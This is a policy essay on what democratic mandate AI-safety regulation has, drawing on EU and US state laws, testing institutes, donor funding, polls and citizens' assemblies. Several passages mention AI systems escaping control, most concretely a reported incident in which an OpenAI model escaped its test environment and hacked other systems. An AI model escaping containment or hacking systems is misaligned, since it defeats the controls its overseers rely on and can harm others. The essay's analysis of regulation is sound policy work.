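People who give up several weekends to discuss climate change may care about it more than most. The British organisers partly corrected for this by choosing members whose levels of concern reflected the public's. More importantly, the French and British governments had already set the targets, and the citizens discussed how to reach them. The assemblies are therefore good evidence of which burdens informed people consider fair, but we can learn little from them about whether those people would put climate change first.

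### What carries over to AI

The tail argument is stronger for AI because the worst outcome is the death of everyone, which no formula can reasonably treat as a 13 per cent loss of income. But it is also shakier, since AI researchers have no equivalent of the physics and ice cores that help climate scientists narrow the range of estimates. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that the IPCC's narrower range made the most extreme warming look less likely.

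Governments could also defend emission cuts by their everyday benefits, which is harder to do for measures against catastrophic AI risk. Labelling deepfakes or compensating fraud victims does nothing to stop an AI system from escaping control. Some measures, such as independent testing and compulsory incident reporting, help with both kinds of harm. To justify other measures against catastrophe, politicians would have to argue openly from the worst-case risk, which climate politicians seldom had to do.

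Quinnipiac's finding that 73 per cent of Americans are concerned about human survival resembles the finding that 69 per cent of people would give up 1 per cent of their income for climate action, but it doesn't mention a cost. Testing rules might keep public support because a few rich developers would pay for them. A limit on computing power could raise prices for small firms that depend on cheap AI, and their owners could revolt as rural drivers did over fuel taxes. Taxing large AI developers and spending the money on workers who lose their jobs to AI could reduce that risk. It would also link catastrophic risk, which the public ranks low, to job loss, which it ranks first. But the French and Canadian experience suggests that people would need to see the payments and trust that they will last.

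An assembly on AI could test whether people accept such a bargain, provided its organisers let members question the priority itself and don't fix the goal in advance. A government that convenes one should say beforehand which decisions are open and who must answer each recommendation. Ireland's parliamentary committee is a better model than Macron's promise, which gave citizens a reason to feel cheated when politicians changed the proposals, as elected politicians normally do.

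## What public mandate does work on catastrophic AI risk have now?

Elected legislators in Europe and three American states have passed laws about severe AI risks, so part of this work has a mandate in the ordinary sense. Most of the rest depends on ministers, company boards and rich donors, whom voters control only loosely or not at all.

### The laws

The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which a model is presumed to have if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

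Legislators defined systemic risk only loosely, as large-scale harm to things such as health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Independent experts then wrote a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, which names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hundreds of companies, academics and campaigners commented on the drafts, so the process was fairly open to *challenge*, but the Parliament never voted on the list. *Revocability* is also weaker than in most national systems. Normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation, so a new majority in the Parliament couldn't repeal these duties by itself.

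California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked a group of experts for advice, and signed SB 53 a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois has since passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

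Ordinary majorities passed these state laws and can repeal them, and the direct costs fall on a few rich developers. The laws are weaker on openness and results. Companies in California may redact parts of their frameworks to protect trade secrets or public safety, and the public has no right to see individual incident reports. It is also much harder to check whether a framework makes anyone safer than to check whether a company has published one.

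Congress has mostly argued about whether states may pass such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In June 2026 two representatives, a Republican and a Democrat, drafted a national framework that would override state laws for three years, and a safety group objected that it did too little about advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). The FRONTIER Act followed in July and would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September would also impose a duty of care on developers (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). These measures are only proposals, so they don't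 give AI safety work a public mandate.

Two-thirds of likely voters seem willing to accept national AI rules in place of state ones, provided Congress writes some. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, highlights that only 16 per cent would bar states from regulating AI. But another 50 per cent would let states regulate only until Congress passes its own law.

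### Public testers and company promises

The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, under another name, to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. It is part of a government department, so a minister answers to Parliament for it and Parliament approves its funding. But it has no statute of its own, and it tests unreleased models only when companies agree. The Biden administration created the American equivalent in 2023, also without a statute, and in 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and narrowed its focus to standards and national security. Governments can easily abolish bodies they created without a legislative vote, which keeps those bodies under political control but makes them a weak defence against a long-term danger.

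The public would give these bodies more authority than they have. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65 per cent preferred compulsory government review of the most advanced models, and 22 per cent preferred voluntary review. About two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans supported authorising the federal testing office.

Company safety frameworks have the weakest claim to a public mandate, considering how many people they affect. Directors approve them and can weaken them. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That is commercially understandable, but it means the public's protection may depend on how careful the least careful competitor is.

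In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested a way around this problem. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggest measuring this by *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of about 4.

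A shared limit would remove some of the pressure to cut corners. But in December Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If he is right, the proposal would fail the test of *results*. It also lacks *authorisation*, because a few companies would decide how much danger everyone else should face. Competition law may force those companies to involve a government, since rivals usually need permission to agree to hold back their products. A government that gave permission could attach conditions and answer to voters for them.

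### Who pays for the research?

Much independent safety research depends on a few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025 and gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2025 it offered about $40 million for technical research in a single round. AI companies also employ many of the field's researchers.

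The political philosopher Rob Reich argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is a form of power, and that foundations answer to neither customers nor voters. Taxpayers also contribute, because a rich American donor can save up to 35 cents in tax for every dollar given. A $40 million gift may therefore cost the Treasury $14 million. Reich still thinks foundations can be justified in a democracy if they pay for long-term experiments that companies and elected governments avoid. Research on catastrophic AI risk, which voters rank low, fits that description well.

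Donor-funded research on catastrophic AI risk doesn't need special consent from the public just because donations get a tax break, since legislatures chose to subsidise giving of all kinds. The case for scrutiny is much stronger when the same donors pay people to advise legislators or draft bills.

### What Americans tell pollsters they want

Support for regulating AI is broad. In Annenberg Public Policy Center interviews in summer 2026, 68 per cent of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 per cent said that it had done too much. In two online polls, support ranged from 59 per cent for strict regulation (Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*) to almost nine in ten for several measures (Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 2026). The table lists these results with other polls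 from 2026.

| Poll | Proposal | For | Against | Drawback mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June | Independent review before release | 89% | 11% | None |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Independent safety standards | 86% | 9% | Slower development |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% | None |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
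| AI Policy Institute, June | Formal review before release | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Rutgers University, July–August | Strict instead of minimal regulation | 59% | 25% | Less innovation |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 23% | Government influence over companies, slower development |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Safety standards shared with other countries | 55% | 26% | Limits on American firms while China continues |

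The AI Policy Institute's advocacy is again a reason to check its question wording closely. *AI Toplines* (2026) shows that the question that produced the 78 per cent contains no argument against regulation, although the institute's report states that its central questions included the counterargument. Another question began with the statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI, and 84 per cent then agreed that Congress should deal with it. The institute's polling is also used in lobbying. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), an official of the AI Policy Network cites "our polling" as a reason to legislate now.

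The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, commissioned a survey of 2,000 Americans in autumn 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves it safe. Some respondents probably misread the questions, since 23 per cent called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have meant this, but confusion over the double negative is a more likely explanation.

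Independent pollsters also find that people want caution, though fewer want a halt. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options, and 47 per cent chose to slow down while 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between binding standards and a temporary ban on more powerful systems, only 21 per cent chose the ban. A pause therefore gets far more support when people rate it alone than when they can choose a milder policy. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

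*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Control seems to matter to people about as much as jobs when they are asked what government should do about AI.

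"Human control" is ambiguous. Some respondents were surely thinking of a person checking a computer's decision about a loan. In the Rutgers University survey, fewer than one in ten respondents would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. The ratings were also separate, so they don't show respondents' order of priority.

### Rules from whom?

People want rules for AI but trust hardly anyone to write them. Only 3 per cent of Americans have a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten trust neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans think their own party would handle it better. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), two-thirds expected government policy to fail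 to ensure this. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach, but there was little agreement on who should regulate AI.

In the Bryson Gillette survey, people most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, followed in order by national regulators, independent scientific organisations and AI companies. Respondents to a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey thought policy debates should place 57 per cent of their focus on science and 42 per cent on the public's values.

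This is decent support for independent testing bodies, but poor support for letting scientists decide how much growth to give up for safety, which is largely a question of values. Low trust in politicians also doesn't give their authority to anyone else.

### Does support survive the costs?

In the table, support is between 78 and 89 per cent where the question mentions no drawback. Where the question mentions one, support is mostly between 55 and 65 per cent, although Quinnipiac found 86 per cent. The proposals also differ, so the drawbacks may explain only part of the gap. Majorities still support the proposals when the questions include opponents' usual arguments. Gallup also found that Americans preferred to keep safety rules even if development slowed, although 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

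None of these drawbacks would obviously harm the respondent, though. "Slower development" may even sound like a benefit to the 64 per cent who think AI is developing too fast. A real test would include a drawback such as a higher price or a delayed medicine. People care about medical benefits, since 83 per cent in the Bryson Gillette survey called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that matches human experts.

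Climate polling suggests how far support could fall. When the monthly cost of climate action rose from $1 to $40, support dropped from 57 to 23 per cent, so about 60 per cent of supporters left. If a personal cost had the same effect on independent AI standards, support would fall from 86 to about 34 per cent:

86 × (1 − 0.6) ≈ 34

Nobody knows whether support for AI safeguards would fall if people had to bear the costs. AI standards might add very little to household bills, and people may fear AI more than global warming. A pollster could find out by telling randomly assigned groups that the rules would cost them nothing, $5 or $20 a month, or would delay a new cancer drug by a year, and then comparing their support. Until someone does this, the polls show a mandate only for safeguards that respondents don't have to pay for themselves.

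### Do a few donors and companies set the agenda?

Cremer and Kemp complain that a small, unusual group has defined the danger. Funding raises a more practical version of the same concern. In 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. If the same donors pay for the research, the policy staff and some of the campaigns, legislators may hear one view from several sources that seem independent.

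The second half of the objection is about industry. A company that warns of its product's terrifying power also advertises that power to investors, and costly rules may keep out smaller rivals. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances between moral campaigners and businesses that stand to profit "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased demand for illegal liquor.

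The industry's behaviour fits this theory badly. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, although it applied only to very expensive models. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Brockman helped finance Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who favour strict AI rules. Brockman was later one of the two people who proposed limits on capability, so it is hard to treat the industry as having a single plan. Companies may well prefer limits they design themselves to limits designed by a legislature.

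Funders with a stake in AI policy back both sides of the debate. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public pays little attention to an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine the outcome, and that in the United States this currently favours faster development. Removing the safety donors from the debate would leave the decision to a different small group.

The broad support for testing and incident reporting also weakens the objection, since a narrow group could hardly have tricked four-fifths of the country into wanting safeguards. But that support is only for the general direction of policy. Voters did not choose the four risks in the European code or California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the objection still has force on details like these. Legislators could address much of it by making advisers disclose who funds them, paying critics to examine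 proposals, and voting on the definitions themselves.

### Putting the question to citizens

Several organisations have already asked ordinary people to deliberate about AI:

- A People's Panel of 11 members of the British public followed the events around the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and made recommendations.
- Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens over three weekends in 2024 to discuss AI in the European Union.
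- Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll in 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, mostly about how chatbots should behave.
- Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The result overlapped by roughly half with the principles Anthropic had written itself.

These exercises show that people without technical training can discuss AI sensibly. The Anthropic project also shows that the public's rules can differ a good deal from a company's. But none of the exercises was designed to test whether informed citizens would rank catastrophic risk higher, and two were projects of companies that sell AI and kept the final say.

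Finding out would take a larger group than most assemblies have. Suppose that 60 people rank AI dangers before and after a weekend of discussion. Fifteen of them move catastrophic risk into first place and six move it out, for a net gain of nine people, or 15 percentage points. The margin of error for such a change is

1.96 × √(15 + 6 − 9² ÷ 60) ÷ 60 ≈ 14 points

The true change could then be anywhere from 1 to 29 points. With 200 people and the same proportions, the margin falls to about 8 points. The organisers would also need a similar group that answered the questions twice and did nothing else, in case the news changed people's minds that weekend.

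The briefing material would matter even more than the numbers. It should be approved both by researchers who think an AI takeover is likely and by those who think the idea absurd, and it should show members what they would give up under each option. Governments had already set the goals of the French and British climate assemblies, but this assembly would have to be free to keep job loss ranked first.

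### Safeguards that serve both

Governments don't have to settle the ranking before they act. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups that rated messages moment by moment as they listened. In the first round, participants supported six government measures, including federal testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. The groups were small, and the document names no sponsor, but the result makes sense because people can want the same law for different reasons.

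Incident reporting helps with both everyday and catastrophic harms if the law defines an incident broadly. An agency that receives reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm and of agents escaping test environments could look for common causes. California's definition is too narrow for this, because most scams and harms to individual children would not count. But if the definition is very broad, an office that receives 10,000 complaints about fraud could easily miss the three reports about a model that evades control.

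*Outside audits* also address both everyday harms and catastrophic risk, since an auditor with access to a model can test how it treats a distressed teenager and whether it would help make a pathogen. But the tests need different experts, so the public's priorities matter when a testing body with money for ten more people has to choose between child psychologists and virologists.

Liability, the duty to pay for harm, works much better for everyday harms than for catastrophic ones. If a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $5 trillion in damage and the damage occurs, its own assets could pay for at most 1% of it.

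Expected harm to society: 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

Expected cost to the company: 0.001 × $50 billion = $50 million

The company can't lose more than it has, so it has a financial reason to spend only a hundredth of what the danger justifies. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial remedy in which courts impose extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes, and developers carry insurance. That would give companies a reason to prevent such accidents, provided that some happen before a catastrophe does.

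Some safeguards against catastrophe make everyday harms worse. Scanning every conversation for signs of weapons research would reduce privacy, which, of the 13 areas in Annenberg's surveys, respondents most expected AI to damage. Restricting powerful models to a few approved companies might keep them from terrorists but would concentrate power, another common fear. A legislature has to defend these trade-offs openly because it can't present such measures as benefiting everyone.

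### Jobs and children as a way in

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend mobilising people through their worries about jobs, children and relationships, then directing public pressure towards testing, audits, liability and whistleblower protection. They compare this with environmentalism, which joined separate concerns about air, wildlife and energy into one lasting cause. They admit that the plan could stop at shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots, and that it isn't guaranteed to help with catastrophic risk.

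Campaigners can be candid while choosing which true reasons to emphasise, and these ones published their strategy for anyone to read. A mother who wants chatbots tested because they might harm her son gets what she asked for when a law requires testing, and it doesn't matter much that the campaign's founders had extinction in mind.

Jobs are a more troubling case. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was job loss, including his own. Suppose a campaign about jobs won over drivers like him and led to a law requiring tests of whether AI models can help make a pathogen. The law might be excellent, but self-driving trucks would replace the drivers just as quickly. If the organisers had expected this, they would have used the drivers' fear to pass a law that didn't address it. When the drivers noticed, they might trust the next warning about AI even less.

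The strategy might also produce a mandate that represents some people better than others. Trippenbach and colleagues sorted their respondents in five countries into 20 groups and picked out the ones most likely to act. The two they focus on represent about 51 million people, roughly a tenth of the adults in those countries. Members of the first are highly educated, mostly work in mid-level white-collar jobs, and are twice as likely as the average respondent to think that AI could soon do almost all of their work. Members of the second are fairly affluent and socially progressive, and feel less vulnerable at work. A movement that started with these groups could fairly speak for office workers who fear automation. It would have a weaker claim to speak for people on low incomes, who were also more worried about AI than the average respondent.

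Engagious found a more open approach that also seems to work. Its script began with jobs, children and privacy, then explicitly described catastrophic risks and called for regulation. In the first round, warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei failed to persuade conservatives. In the second, the firm replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had never heard of it, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer seemed far-fetched to them. This supports the idea that a real case moves people more than a warning, although the firm changed other parts of the script at the same time.

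A campaign that states its full purpose can also test its mandate. It could ask people to back a specific law on AI testing, and tell a random half of them who is funding the campaign and that its main aim is to prevent human extinction. If support is about the same in both halves, the organisers can fairly claim that those people want the law. If support falls sharply in the informed half, the campaign does not have a mandate for its main aim, despite the signatures it collected.
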